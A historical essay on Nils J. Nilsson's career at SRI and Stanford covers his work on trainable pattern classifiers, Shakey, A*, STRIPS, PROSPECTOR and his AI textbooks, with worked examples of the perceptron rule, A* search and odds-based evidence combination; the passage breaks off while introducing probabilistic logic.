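# Nils J. Nilsson (1933–2019): his career at SRI and Stanford and his writing on automation

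## Education, the Air Force and trainable pattern classifiers, 1933–1965

Nils J. Nilsson (1933–2019) was an American engineer and computer scientist who spent about fifty years working on artificial intelligence (AI), first at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and then at Stanford University. He is best known for A*, a method for finding the shortest path between two points, and for Shakey, which Axios' *Remembering an AI pioneer* (2019) described as the first robot able to plan a complex route on its own. Before working on either, he worked on radar and on machines that learn to recognise patterns. His book *Learning Machines* (1965) set out the mathematics of such pattern-recognising machines.

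### From Saginaw to SRI

Nilsson was born in Saginaw, Michigan, on 6 February 1933. He moved to Southern California with his family at eleven and went to high school in Glendale. At Stanford, a programme let him work directly towards a master's degree, so he never took a bachelor's. According to Stanford News' *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86* (2019), he received the master's in 1956 and a doctorate in electrical engineering in 1958. His thesis, under Willis Harman, applied game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent, to receiving radar signals.

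That subject is related to his later work, because detecting a radar echo means deciding between two categories, echo or no echo, from a noisy measurement. Nilsson made this connection in his history of AI, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Cambridge University Press, 2010), where he explained that the statistical technique for telling which of two tones is present in a noisy radio signal can also be used to recognise patterns.

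The Air Force then stationed him for three years at its Rome Air Development Center in New York State, where he researched radar techniques and signal analysis. He was also a lecturer in electrical engineering at Syracuse University. These details come from a staff biography in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements* (Nilsson and Rosen, 1964), a research proposal that he and his SRI manager sent to the same Rome centre. He joined SRI in the summer of 1961 (July in his own history, August in the biography).

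Stanford University had founded SRI to do contract research. According to Stanford News, the institute was still affiliated with the university in 1961; it became independent in 1970 and took the name SRI International in 1977. Outside clients, many of them government agencies, paid for particular studies, which SRI's staff carried out. Nilsson was therefore not a professor in these years, and each line of his research needed a sponsor. But by early 1964 he had taught courses on learning machines at both Stanford and Berkeley while working for SRI.

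### The MINOS machines

The group he joined built neural networks, building on the work of Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Since 1957 Rosenblatt had been developing perceptrons, his name for networks of simple artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. Training consists of changing the weights. Rosenblatt's most successful method changed them only after an error.

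At SRI, the physicist and engineer Charles Rosen ran a laboratory trying to etch microscopic vacuum tubes onto a solid surface. Rosen guessed that circuits of these tubes might be useful if engineers could train them by Rosenblatt's method, and SRI hired Rosenblatt as a consultant. A team under Alfred "Ted" Brain had nearly finished a small network, MINOS, when Nilsson came for his interview in 1960. Brain built hardware because he thought computer simulation was too slow, and he designed magnetic devices to store the weights. Rosenblatt's own machine stored its weights in motor-driven volume controls, which he wanted to replace with Brain's magnetic devices.

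The US Army Signal Corps was the main sponsor from 1958 to 1967. It mostly wanted a machine that could recognise the symbols on military maps, but the group also tried to recognise hand-printed characters and tanks in aerial photographs. When Nilsson arrived, Brain's team was beginning work on a much larger machine, MINOS II.

1. An array of 10 by 10 plastic lenses made 100 copies of the input image.
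2. Each copy passed through its own optical mask, which let through light from one kind of feature, and a photocell compared that light with a threshold. The result was 100 binary values.
3. These values went to 63 artificial neurons, each with 100 magnetic weights, so that the machine had 6,300 weights to adjust.
4. The 63 outputs together picked out one of 64 categories. Each category had its own target string of 63 binary digits, and the machine chose the category whose target lay nearest to the actual output.

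Nilsson and Brain took the targets from a set of 64 strings, any two of which differ in exactly 32 places, so as many as 15 of the 63 neurons could be wrong without changing the decision.

A later version, MINOS III, joined an array of 1,024 lenses to a small computer, the SDS 910. The best accuracy figures on record come from this period, when John Munson, Peter Hart and Richard Duda led work on reading programmers' handwritten FORTRAN coding sheets, which used 46 characters. *Graphical-Data-Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* (Duda, Hart and Munson, 1967) describes an experiment that trained a classifier on the printing of twenty people and tested it on four others. Given one view of each character, the classifier got about 40% wrong. Pooling its responses to nine slightly shifted views reduced the error to 18.8%, the group's lowest at the time.

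Munson reported better results in a 1968 paper in the conference proceedings of the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), using two feature-extraction programs together. The classifier correctly identified 97% of characters when it had trained on the same person's printing, and 85% when it had trained on printing by 32 people and was tested on printing by 17 others. The second figure is the fairer measure of a machine meant for general use.

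Duda and Hart therefore added a program that used the grammar of FORTRAN. The classifier gave it a ranked list of guesses for each character, such as D with confidence 90 and O with confidence 10, and the program searched for the legal statement with the highest total confidence. Nilsson reports that the whole system was just over 98% accurate on material outside the training set, and calls this a significant achievement for the 1960s. It was, though the grammar accounts for a good part of that accuracy. Munson simulated the scanning, feature extraction and classification on the SDS 910 instead of using Brain's hardware, and some runs took days.

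### The mathematics of *Learning Machines*

Nilsson's part in this work was largely theoretical. By 1964 he headed the Learning Machine Group, and in 1965 McGraw-Hill published his *Learning Machines: Foundations of Trainable Pattern-Classifying Systems*. The US National Academy of Engineering counts it among the earliest books on neural networks.

The book treats a pattern as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For MINOS II, these would be the 100 values from the photocells. A classifier computes a score for each category and picks the highest, and the formula for each score is called a discriminant function. *Linear Separability of Signal Space as a Basis for Adaptive Mechanisms*, a project report (Nilsson, 1964), presents this concept as one of the programme's two main contributions, because it gave researchers a common way to organize what they already knew. The standard statistical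 rule also works this way. Its discriminant function is the probability of the category times the probability of seeing the pattern in that category.

The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum of the pattern's numbers. With two categories, only the difference between the two scores matters, so a single weighted sum is enough. A positive sum puts the pattern in the first category, and a negative sum puts it in the second. The patterns that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in more. Adding an extra input that is always 1 makes a separate threshold unnecessary, because that input's weight takes its place.

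The error-correction rule finds the weights by going through the patterns one at a time. It adds a pattern to the weights if the pattern should score above zero but doesn't, and subtracts it if it should score below zero but doesn't. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose the weights start at (0,0,0). The pattern (1,0,1) should score above zero and (0,1,1) below zero. The last number in each pattern is the constant input.

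| Pattern shown | Score with current weights | Correction | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | 0, should be above zero | add | (1,0,1) |
| (0,1,1) | 1, should be below zero | subtract | (1,−1,0) |
| (1,0,1) | 1, correct | none | (1,−1,0) |
| (0,1,1) | −1, correct | none | (1,−1,0) |

Two corrections are enough here. In general, if some set of weights classifies every training pattern correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The patterns can be presented in any order, as long as each one keeps recurring. H. David Block, a mathematician working with Rosenblatt, was the first to prove this result, known as the convergence theorem. Albert Novikoff at SRI found a more elegant proof, and Nilsson put a version of it in his book.

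The argument begins by reversing the sign of every pattern in the second category, so that correct weights score above zero on all patterns and every correction is an addition. Suppose that some weight vector u of length 1 scores at least some γ > 0 on every pattern, and that no pattern is longer than R. Each correction moves the weights w at least γ further in the direction of u, so after k corrections the length of w is at least kγ. A correction happens only when the current weights score the pattern at or below zero, so it raises the squared length of w by at most R², and after k corrections the squared length is at most kR². Together these bounds give k²γ² ≤ kR², so k can never exceed R²/γ². In the example, R² is 2 and the best possible γ² is ½, so the limit is four corrections, and the rule needed two.

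Calculating the limit requires γ, which is unknown until the problem is solved, so Nilsson and Rosen judged the limit of little use for estimating training time. If no flat boundary separates the two categories, the corrections never stop, although the weights remain bounded. The theorem also covers only the patterns used in training and does not guarantee correct classification of new ones, which a sponsor with many unread maps would care about.

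Thomas Cover had recently shown that when random patterns of D numbers each are labelled at random, and D is large, a single neuron can almost certainly learn the labels if there are fewer than 2D patterns and almost certainly cannot if there are more. At exactly 2D the chance is one half. Each neuron in MINOS II had 100 weights, so it could be expected to learn nearly any labelling of 150 random patterns, including a meaningless one. Success on so small a training set is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron has learned anything real.

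### The limits of one layer

Some simple distinctions have no flat boundary. For example, a classifier with two binary inputs might need to give a positive score only when exactly one input is 1. No straight line separates the points that should score positive, (0,1) and (1,0), from the points that should not, (0,0) and (1,1).

One remedy was to give the neuron extra inputs calculated from the original ones. With the product of the two inputs as a third input, the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ solves the problem. The training rule and the theorem still apply because the score is still a weighted sum of the inputs. Nilsson and Rosen gave the curved boundaries produced this way a prominent place in their survey. However, adding all the squares and pairwise products of 100 inputs raises the number of weights from 101 to 5,151, and someone still has to choose which products to include.

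The other remedy was a second layer of adjustable neurons. Several neurons could, for example, vote on each pattern as a committee, which let the network form complicated boundaries from a few flat pieces. But when the committee was wrong, it was unclear which member's weights should change, a problem that doesn't arise with a single neuron. Nilsson and Rosen wrote in February 1964 that no training theorem for committees was known, only rules of thumb that had done well in experiments. Block, Nilsson and Duda (1963), in *Determination and Detection of Features in Patterns*, had tried to train the first layer by finding a small set of simple features from which all the patterns could be assembled. They had methods for restricted sets of patterns but did not solve the general problem.

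MINOS II had 6,300 adjustable weights in a single layer. The optical masks in front of them were fixed, so training could only reweight features that an engineer had already chosen. According to the NAE, neural networks fell out of favour in the 1970s and came back decades later, with cheaper computing and large data sets.

### From classifiers to a robot

The dates suggest that SRI's move into robotics was not a retreat from this work. In February 1964 Nilsson proposed thirteen more months of theoretical work to the Air Force, including work on layered networks, and only two months later he wrote another proposal, for an intelligent robot. The Army continued to support MINOS until 1967. *Perceptrons*, the book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple networks can compute, came out in 1969, too late to have caused the move. SRI's work may even have influenced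 the book. *Programming Paradigms*, a 1989 magazine column, reported evidence that Minsky had visited SRI and knew of the MINOS results in the 1960s.

Nilsson (1964) addressed *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)* to the Pentagon's research directorate on behalf of a study group under Rosen. He argued that progress in pattern recognition, learning systems and information processing had made a larger programme possible. He defined an intelligent automaton as a machine that acceptably performs "tasks that normally require more or less continuous human control or intervention", and he returned to this idea of defining such a machine by the work it does forty years later. He thought machines could already play checkers and translate Russian roughly, while composing music and making executive decisions were far off. He aimed at tasks of intermediate difficulty, including obeying spoken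 commands, controlling a city's traffic and driving an unmanned vehicle.

A classifier alone could do none of these, because it outputs only the name of a category. Nilsson's plan kept pattern recognition as one of three research problems and extended it to sequences of events, such as a flash followed by a loud noise, smoke and rising heat. The second problem, which was new to the group, was how a machine could set its own sub-goals and choose actions to reach them. The third was building such a machine. For the first phase, which he expected to take three years, he proposed a mobile machine that would learn to carry out tasks in a changing environment.

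## Shakey, A* and STRIPS, 1966–1972

Nilsson proposed the robot in April 1964, but it had no funding for almost two years. The idea was originally Rosen's. In 1963 he had written a memo suggesting a mobile "automaton" that would combine neural networks, SRI's speciality until then, with reasoning programs like those being developed at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere. He and Nilsson made repeated trips to the Pentagon to interest the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and they hired Minsky as a consultant for two weeks in August 1964. Ivan Sutherland, who ran ARPA's computing office, issued a statement of work that November but then left the agency, and the contract did not start until 17 March 1966. ARPA funded the work, and the Air Force centre in Rome where Nilsson had served administered the contract.

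SRI titled its early project reports *Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance*, which suggests the use its sponsor had in mind. According to Nilsson, a main challenge for the researchers was to make several separate AI techniques work together in one machine. Rosen, Nilsson, Hart and Bertram Raphael each led the work at some stage, and most of the results had several authors. Raphael had joined SRI from Berkeley in 1965, after a doctorate at MIT.

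### The robot and its software

Shakey, named for the way it shook when it stopped abruptly, was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range finder and whisker-like bump detectors. It moved about a set of rooms joined by doorways, with walls low enough for the researchers to see over. They set up the rooms to simplify visual processing as much as they could. The large boxes were various shades of red, which looked dark to the camera and bright to the infrared range finder, and a dark baseboard separated the pale walls from the pale floor.

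The main programs ran on a separate computer, which communicated with the vehicle by radio. This was at first an SDS 940 and later a PDP-10, whose main memory of 192K words came to less than one megabyte. Even that was four and a half times what the SDS 940 had offered. Nilsson describes the software as three layers, with planning at the top, but different programs made the plans and supervised them, so it is clearer to count four:

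1. The lowest layer drove the motors and collected readings from the sensors.
2. Above it, a set of programs carried out simple actions, such as going to a position, pushing a box or passing through a doorway. They also processed the camera's pictures.
3. STRIPS, the planner, put these actions together into a plan.
4. PLANEX supervised the plan while Shakey carried it out.

In one experiment an operator typed "Use BOX2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK", using the computer's labels for the door and the room. A program by L. Stephen Coles translated the command into a logical statement, BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), that Shakey had to make true. STRIPS then found a sequence of actions for Shakey to reach the room, which did not adjoin its own, and push the box in front of the door. The computer saved a generalised version of this plan and Shakey set off. The researchers had arranged for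 it to meet an unexpected obstacle on the way. PLANEX then found another version of the saved plan, and Shakey continued to the same room by a somewhat different route.

The second layer could deal with smaller mishaps by itself. If a box slipped off the bar that Shakey pushed with, contact sensors in the bar detected this, and the program moved Shakey back into position to push again. Nilsson and Duda devised the format for these programs, which they called Markov tables. At each step, the program ran whichever possible action was closest to achieving its goal. If the action worked, one closer to the goal usually became possible, and if it failed, the program picked another. Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs of the 1990s work in much the same way.

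Shakey's vision was less dependable. Claude Brice and Claude Fennema wrote routines that divided a picture into regions of nearly uniform brightness. Duda and Hart found straight edges with a modern form of the Hough transform, which picks out the long lines best supported by many short fragments. The team used these methods to answer narrow questions, such as where a box stood or whether the floor ahead was clear, rather than to interpret whole scenes. Shakey estimated its position by counting wheel turns, and the estimate gradually drifted. One routine corrected it by comparing where the corner of a room appeared with where it should have appeared. According to SRI's 1971 report, the region-finding routines frequently merged two walls that met at a corner, and shadows and reflections still caused false alarms.

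### A* and the shortest path

To cross a room full of obstacles, Shakey needed a route through waypoints near their corners. The computer could work out which waypoints had a clear straight line between them. Navigation then became a search for the shortest path through a graph, a set of points, called nodes, joined by links that each have a length. Some existing methods guaranteed the shortest path but could be slow on difficult problems.

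Nilsson suggested scoring each waypoint by its straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring obstacles, and exploring from the lowest-scoring waypoint first. J. Doran and Donald Michie had used a similar method to search for solutions to sliding-tile puzzles. Raphael saw that the score should also include the distance already travelled. Hart went home and, by his own account, stared at a wall for more than an hour before concluding that the combined score would always lead to a shortest path if the estimate never exceeded the true remaining distance. Nilsson thought Hart and Raphael did most of the hard work on the proofs.

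The resulting algorithm, A*, scores each node n as f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimated cost of getting from n to the goal. A* keeps a list of "open" nodes, which it has reached but not yet explored, and proceeds as follows.

1. Put the start on the open list.
2. Select the open node with the lowest f, preferring a goal if there is a tie.
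3. If that node is the goal, stop and trace the path back to the start.
4. Otherwise remove the node from the list and "expand" it. This means calculating f for each of its neighbours and opening those that are new or that now have a cheaper path. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the start S has a link of length 2 to A and a link of length 1 to B. The goal G is 3 from A and 6 from B. The estimated distances to G are h(A) = 3, which is correct, and h(B) = 5, which is 1 too low.

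| After expanding | Open nodes and scores | Next node selected |
|---|---|---|
| S | A: 2 + 3 = 5; B: 1 + 5 = 6 | A |
| A | G: 5 + 0 = 5; B: 6 | G, at a cost of 5 |

A* returns the path S–A–G without expanding B, although B is nearer the start. If h(A) is raised to 6, twice the true cost from A to G, A scores 8, so A* expands B first and reaches G at a cost of 7. Since 7 is less than 8, A* then selects G and stops, returning a path two units longer than S–A–G.

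The example also shows why Raphael's addition mattered. If h(A) is 3 again and h(B) is 2, still a safe underestimate, a search that ranked nodes by h alone would go through B and stop at a cost of 7. A* would also expand B first, but A's score of 5 would then be lower than 7, so it would expand A next and return the correct path.

A* finds a shortest path if no estimate is too high and every link costs at least some fixed positive amount. To prove this, let C be the cost of a shortest path, and let n be the first node on that path that is still open. A* has already expanded every node before n at its lowest cost, so g(n) is also the lowest possible. Because h(n) is not too high, f(n) is at most C. If A* has reached the goal only by a worse path, the goal's score is more than C, since h is zero there. A* must therefore select n before it can stop at the goal. The search cannot go on forever,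 because paths with enough links cost more than C.

SRI issued the work in June 1967 as a 24-page report, *A formal basis for the heuristic determination of minimum cost paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1967). After other journals rejected the paper, the engineering journal *IEEE Transactions on Systems Science and Cybernetics* received it in November 1967 and published it in July 1968.

### How efficient is A*?

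The journal version, *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968), also makes a claim about efficiency, which caused more trouble than the guarantee. The efficiency claim applies to consistent estimates. An estimate is consistent if its value at one node is never more than the cost of travelling to a second node plus its value there. For example, an estimate of 8 at one city and 1 at another city six units along the road is inconsistent, because 6 + 1 is less than 8.

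Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that, when estimates are consistent and no scores tie, any other algorithm that always finds a shortest path and has no more information than A* must expand every node that A* expands. If such an algorithm skipped a node whose score was below the length of the shortest path, its information could not rule out a shorter path through that node, so it would miss the shortest path on some graph. When scores tie, A* can expand a few extra nodes, depending on which tied node it chooses.

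The theorem concerns the number of nodes expanded, not computing time. The straight-line estimate is √(x² + y²), where x and y are the east–west and north–south distances to the goal, and calculating a square root at every node took time. The three authors pointed out that (x + y)/2 was also safe and quicker to calculate, though it meant expanding some extra nodes. They also suggested x + y for users who would accept an occasional path that was not the shortest.

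Four years later, they dropped the consistency condition from the theorem. Ron Colman, a professor at California State University, Fullerton, had written to say that their proof did not use it. In *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1972), they agreed and extended the efficiency claim to any estimate that never exceeds the true cost.

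The correction was wrong, as Dechter and Pearl showed in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (1985). Another algorithm can use information from elsewhere in the graph to detect that an estimate is much too low. In their counterexample, A* expands a node with an estimate of 1 and then many nodes beyond it. The other algorithm first explores elsewhere and finds a node with an estimate of 20 that is one unit from the first node. The true cost from the first node must therefore be at least 19, which is too much to improve on the path already found, so the algorithm never expands it. A* does not use one node's estimate to correct another's, so it cannot rule the node out this way. Dechter and Pearl also proved that no algorithm is the most efficient in every such case. With consistent estimates, the original claim holds, apart from ties. Straight-line distance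 is consistent, so the mistake did not affect Shakey's navigation.

### STRIPS and the frame problem

A* found Shakey a route across one room, but fetching a box from a distant room took a sequence of actions. SRI first tried to plan these sequences with logic alone. The computer stored nearly two hundred statements about Shakey's world, such as AT(ROBOT,7,5) for its position and JOINSROOMS(D1,R1,R2) for a doorway. A theorem-proving program called QA3 tried to prove that a situation existed in which the goal was true. A successful proof supplied the list of actions leading to that situation.

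This method required the researchers to write statements listing what each action left unchanged, because logic alone does not imply that pushing one box leaves the others where they are. QA3 had to reason with these statements at every step. AI researchers call this the frame problem. QA3 could produce plans of two or three steps, but much longer ones exhausted the computer's memory.

Nilsson proposed the opposite convention, in which everything stays the same unless an action's description lists it as changing. Each description has a precondition that must be true before the action, a delete list of facts that may stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. A year or so earlier, Carl Hewitt, a doctoral student at MIT, had been developing a language called PLANNER with similar ways of updating facts.

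Shakey had no arm, but stacking blocks is a simple way to show how such a description works. Suppose that block A is on block C, and that B and C are on a table. This is the rule for moving A from C to B:

| Part of the rule | Statements |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A is on C; nothing is on A; nothing is on B |
| Delete list | A is on C; nothing is on B |
| Add list | A is on B; nothing is on C |

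The computer removes the statements in the delete list, inserts those in the add list, and copies everything else, so it does not need to prove that B is still on the table.

This made the frame problem manageable for Shakey, but whoever writes the rule has to think of every effect. If the computer also stored A's height above the floor, the rule would have to delete the old height and add the new one. Otherwise a false statement would remain in the model after the move.

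Richard Fikes, who joined SRI in 1969 after a doctorate under Allen Newell at Carnegie, suggested searching for a plan by means–ends analysis. The method came from the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. The planner looks for an action whose add list contains something the goal requires, and makes any unmet preconditions of that action into new goals. If the goal is to have A on B, it finds the rule above. If another block is on B, clearing B becomes the next goal. The planner works backwards until it has a sequence of actions that can start from the present situation.

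STRIPS therefore kept the theorem prover but used it only to check whether a goal or precondition followed from the facts in a single situation. Means–ends search handled the steps from one situation to the next. Fikes wrote the program, and *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note from October of that year, described it. By then NASA was also a sponsor. On the PDP-10, the program took about two minutes to make a typical plan of six or so actions.

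### Reusing and repairing plans

STRIPS first produced a plan for particular places and objects, for example a move from position (3,7) to position (8,14). The computer then replaced these values with variables so that the plan would work for other journeys, but it had to preserve the relationships between them. A plan to go through a door and push a box on the other side, for instance, works with a different door only if that door leads to the room with the box.

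The computer stored the generalised plan in a triangle table, a format that Munson first suggested and that he, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson developed around 1970. The table recorded what each action needed and what it brought about. From this, PLANEX could tell what had to be true for the rest of the plan to work, starting from any point in it. A simplified example is a plan to go to a door, pass through it from room 1 to room 2, and push a box there:

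| Actions still to do | What must be true first |
|---|---|
| Go to the door, pass through it, push the box | Shakey is in room 1; the door leads to room 2; the box is in room 2 |
| Pass through the door, push the box | Shakey is beside the door in room 1; the door leads to room 2; the box is in room 2 |
| Push the box | Shakey and the box are both in room 2 |

PLANEX looked for the row nearest the end of the plan whose conditions were true, and continued from there. If Shakey failed to get through the door but was still beside it, the second row applied and Shakey tried again. If it was already in room 2, only the push remained. PLANEX could also fill in the variables differently, for instance with another door, so Shakey did not always need a new plan when it met an obstacle. The door-blocking experiment showed this kind of recovery.

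### What Shakey could not do

In 1969 Coles gave Shakey the most elaborate task in SRI's reports, which was to push a box off a platform. Shakey could not climb the platform, so it pushed a ramp up to it and rolled up the ramp. Coles based the task on a well-known puzzle in which a monkey has to move a box and climb on it to reach some bananas. Shakey's task required indirect reasoning because the command did not mention a ramp.

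The researchers were frank about the limits of robots like theirs. In one of the project's reports, they called the typical robot's world "a dull sort of place", where nothing changed unless the robot changed it and time stood still until it moved. The robot could not accept a second task until it had finished the first, even if the two were closely related. Most systems of the time also could not make plans with loops or alternatives, such as trying one door and using another if the first was shut.

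In November 1970, *Life* published Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shakey, the First Electronic Person". It quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, but he later denied making that forecast. The headline seems exaggerated for a robot that could mistake a shadow for an obstacle. The article is good evidence of the excitement around Shakey, but SRI's own reports are a much better guide to what the robot could do.

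Funding ended in 1972. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, had moved towards applied work in the early 1970s and declined to support a follow-on project. Nilsson called the decision unfortunate because research on planning and vision had gathered momentum. He also thought that Shakey was perhaps ahead of its time and that practical robots of this kind needed much more research and better computers.

SRI also had to drop a plan to give Shakey a better planner. Earl Sacerdoti, a Stanford student working at SRI, had written ABSTRIPS, which first made a rough plan using only the most important preconditions and then filled in the detail. This took much less searching than working out every detail from the beginning. He followed it with NOAH, which could leave the order of some steps undecided until it had worked out their details. Later planners at SRI and Edinburgh built on these ideas.

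### Which parts remain in use

Shakey's techniques stayed in use long after the robot was retired. Developers still use improved versions of many of its vision methods, including the Hough transform. A* became the most widely used of the techniques. The chief technical officer of a vehicle-navigation company told Hart in 2002 that most of the industry used a variant of it, and a games consultant told Nilsson in 2003 that it was by far the most used pathfinding algorithm in computer games. Large route-planning services now generally get faster results from methods that process the map in advance. A* also needs a lot of memory because it stores every node it reaches, so researchers have developed versions that need less.

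Theorists are still working out where A*'s guarantees apply. Dechter and Pearl identified five situations in which A* was optimally efficient. In *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, Holte and Zilles studied problems in which the cost of a path need not be the sum of the costs of its links, and found that three of the five situations carry over to this wider setting and one does not.

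More efficient planners replaced the STRIPS program, but many still describe an action by its preconditions, delete list and add list.

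## Research leadership, textbooks and Stanford, 1973–1998

After Shakey, an autonomous robot, SRI's AI researchers turned to programs that advised people. The first, the Computer-based Consultant, was meant to guide a novice mechanic through a repair as an experienced colleague would. ARPA funded the project, which used work on an air compressor as its test task.

Sacerdoti's planner NOAH worked out the steps. It first gave a broad instruction, such as "attach the pump", and broke it into smaller steps only if the apprentice did not know how to do it. Conversation was harder to handle. Barbara Grosz, then a doctoral student, studied dialogues between experts and apprentices and found that the structure of the task helped determine what a phrase like "the bolt" referred to, which was usually a bolt in the part of the job under way.

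The Stanford Daily's *Obituary* (2019) calls the Consultant a precursor of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Siri also came out of SRI, but from a much later project, and the Consultant was closer to an interactive repair manual than to a general assistant.

The choice of a repair task also suited the sponsor. The Mansfield Amendment, passed in 1969, required research funded by the Defense Department to be relevant to military needs. Nilsson (2013) writes in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, a chapter of his history, that DARPA's managers softened the amendment's effect until about the mid-1970s by describing computer research in terms of its applications. That became harder under George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975, who wanted projects with a definite military use. SRI's DARPA work moved on to LADDER, a program that answered typed English questions about Navy ships.

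### PROSPECTOR and uncertain evidence

SRI found other sponsors, the US Geological Survey and the National Science Foundation, for PROSPECTOR, its best-known advisory program. PROSPECTOR was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. A geologist answered its questions about what he had seen at a site, and it estimated how likely the site was to hold a particular kind of ore.

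Nilsson contributed mainly to the method for combining uncertain evidence, which he published with Duda and Hart in 1976. The method works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For each rule, an expert supplied one number to multiply the odds of ore by if the evidence was present, and another if it was absent.

Suppose the probability of ore is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and finding a certain mineral multiplies the odds by 20. Finding it would raise the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If not finding it halves the odds, the probability would fall to about 5%.

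Often the geologist was unsure whether the mineral was there. Averaging 69% and 5%, weighted by the probability that the mineral was present, could give misleading results because experts' numbers rarely agreed with one another. If the expert also said that 20% of such sites contain the mineral, a user with no information about this site would enter 20%, and the average would put the probability of ore at 18%, nearly double the original 10%, although nobody had learned anything. Duda, Hart and Nilsson therefore bent the line between the two extremes so that entering 20% gave the original 10%. They did not derive this adjustment from probability theory, but it let the program use the numbers that experts gave.

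PROSPECTOR's most famous success was at Mount Tolman in Washington State, where drilling confirmed its prediction of previously unknown molybdenum ore. The result was impressive but limited, because a mining company had already explored part of the site and the program used the company's findings.

### The 1983 presidential address

Nilsson directed SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1980 to 1984. William F. Miller was president of SRI in those years, although Stanford News and The Stanford Daily both report that Nilsson led the whole institute. In 1982–83 Nilsson was also president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the fourth after Newell, Edward Feigenbaum and Minsky.

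In his presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, Nilsson argued that AI was finding its own place among the many subjects that bear on intelligence. He thought the core of AI was declarative knowledge, which a program stores as sentences and reasons with, rather than knowledge built into procedures. A delivery program might have a procedure that keeps heavy lorries off a certain bridge. If it stores the sentence "this bridge carries at most 20 tonnes", it can also use that sentence to help answer a question, explain a detour or plan a repair. A programmer can add the sentence without knowing in advance which of these uses it will have.

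Nilsson did not want programs to rely on logical deduction alone, so his scheme attached procedures and data structures to the sentences. A program could then check whether a lorry was too heavy by comparing two numbers, without proving the answer from the axioms of arithmetic.

He also addressed objections from Minsky and from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley. Minsky had argued in 1974 that ordinary logic is a poor model of common sense because a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. People told that Tweety is a bird conclude that it flies, then withdraw that conclusion when told it is a penguin. By 1983 logicians had answered this objection with "nonmonotonic" logics, which allow such withdrawals but require considerable computation.

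Dreyfus made a more fundamental objection. He held that skilled people do not follow rules at all, even unconsciously, so no collection of sentences could capture what they know. Nilsson's scheme could leave some skills to the attached procedures, but if most of intelligence turned out to be skill in Dreyfus's sense, the sentences would no longer be the core of the scheme.

In the address, Nilsson also proposed a project to build "computer individuals", programs that would exist continuously and never be switched off. Most AI programs of the time retained nothing from one run to the next. He expected the project to stimulate research. He ended by discussing the social responsibility of scientists, and the following year he published an essay on how AI would affect employment.

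Later developments in AI have counted against Nilsson's main claim. The strongest systems since the 2010s have been neural networks, which learn from data and store most of their knowledge in numerical weights. Their success favours Dreyfus's account of skill, though not his doubts about how far computers would get. Declarative knowledge is still used in databases, planners and programs that check proofs, and when Nilsson died Axios reported hopes that combining explicit rules with deep learning would bring the next advance. Nilsson's idea of computer individuals looks more prescient, because AI agents now keep records from one session to the next. The underlying network, however, usually does not continue learning from what the agent does.

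### Three textbooks

Nilsson influenced other researchers as much through his textbooks as through his programs. *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1971) presented AI as search. It taught readers to describe a problem by its possible states and the operators that turn one state into another, then look for a path to the goal with methods such as A*. It also covered splitting a problem into smaller ones, searching game trees and proving theorems. The book applied a few general methods to puzzles, games and robot planning, which had each had their own programs. Rodney Brooks, later a leading critic of robots that plan as Shakey did, wrote in a tribute collected by Axios that the book had introduced him to AI research in 1972.

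*Principles of Artificial Intelligence* followed in 1980. Earlier treatments had usually divided the subject by application, with a chapter each on vision, language, robotics and so on. Nilsson thought these fields had grown too large to cover that way in one book, so he concentrated on ideas they shared. His common framework was the production system, which has three parts:

- a database describing the current situation;
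- rules that change the database when their conditions are true;
- a control strategy that chooses which rule to apply next.

Search, logical deduction and planning with STRIPS rules all fit this framework. Tioga Publishing in Palo Alto published the book in 1980, the date the IT History Society gives. Some accounts date it to 1982 because of a later edition. The book was among the first Western AI textbooks to appear in Chinese. Morgan Kaufmann, which Nilsson co-founded in the 1980s, published later printings and became one of the main publishers of computer science textbooks.

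He then wrote *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) with Michael Genesereth of Stanford. The book is the fullest statement of the position in his address. It starts from declarative knowledge and uses logic as a common language for inference, planning and reasoning about what other agents believe. A chapter on nonmonotonic reasoning deals with the problem Minsky had raised. The book made the subject more precise and more mathematical, but it contained much less on perception or learning from large amounts of data. It would have given a student of the late 1980s an excellent introduction to the logical approach to AI but little preparation for the approach that later prevailed.

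### Probabilistic logic

One chapter of *Logical Foundations* covers reasoning with uncertain beliefs, including a method Nilsson had published in 1986 as *Probabilistic Logic*. PROSPECTOR had combined rules and probabilities by a practical compromise, but Nilsson wanted a principled way to work out what the probabilities of some sentences imply about the probability of another.

He began with the "possible worlds", meaning all the consistent ways the sentences could be true or false. Each world has a probability, these probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

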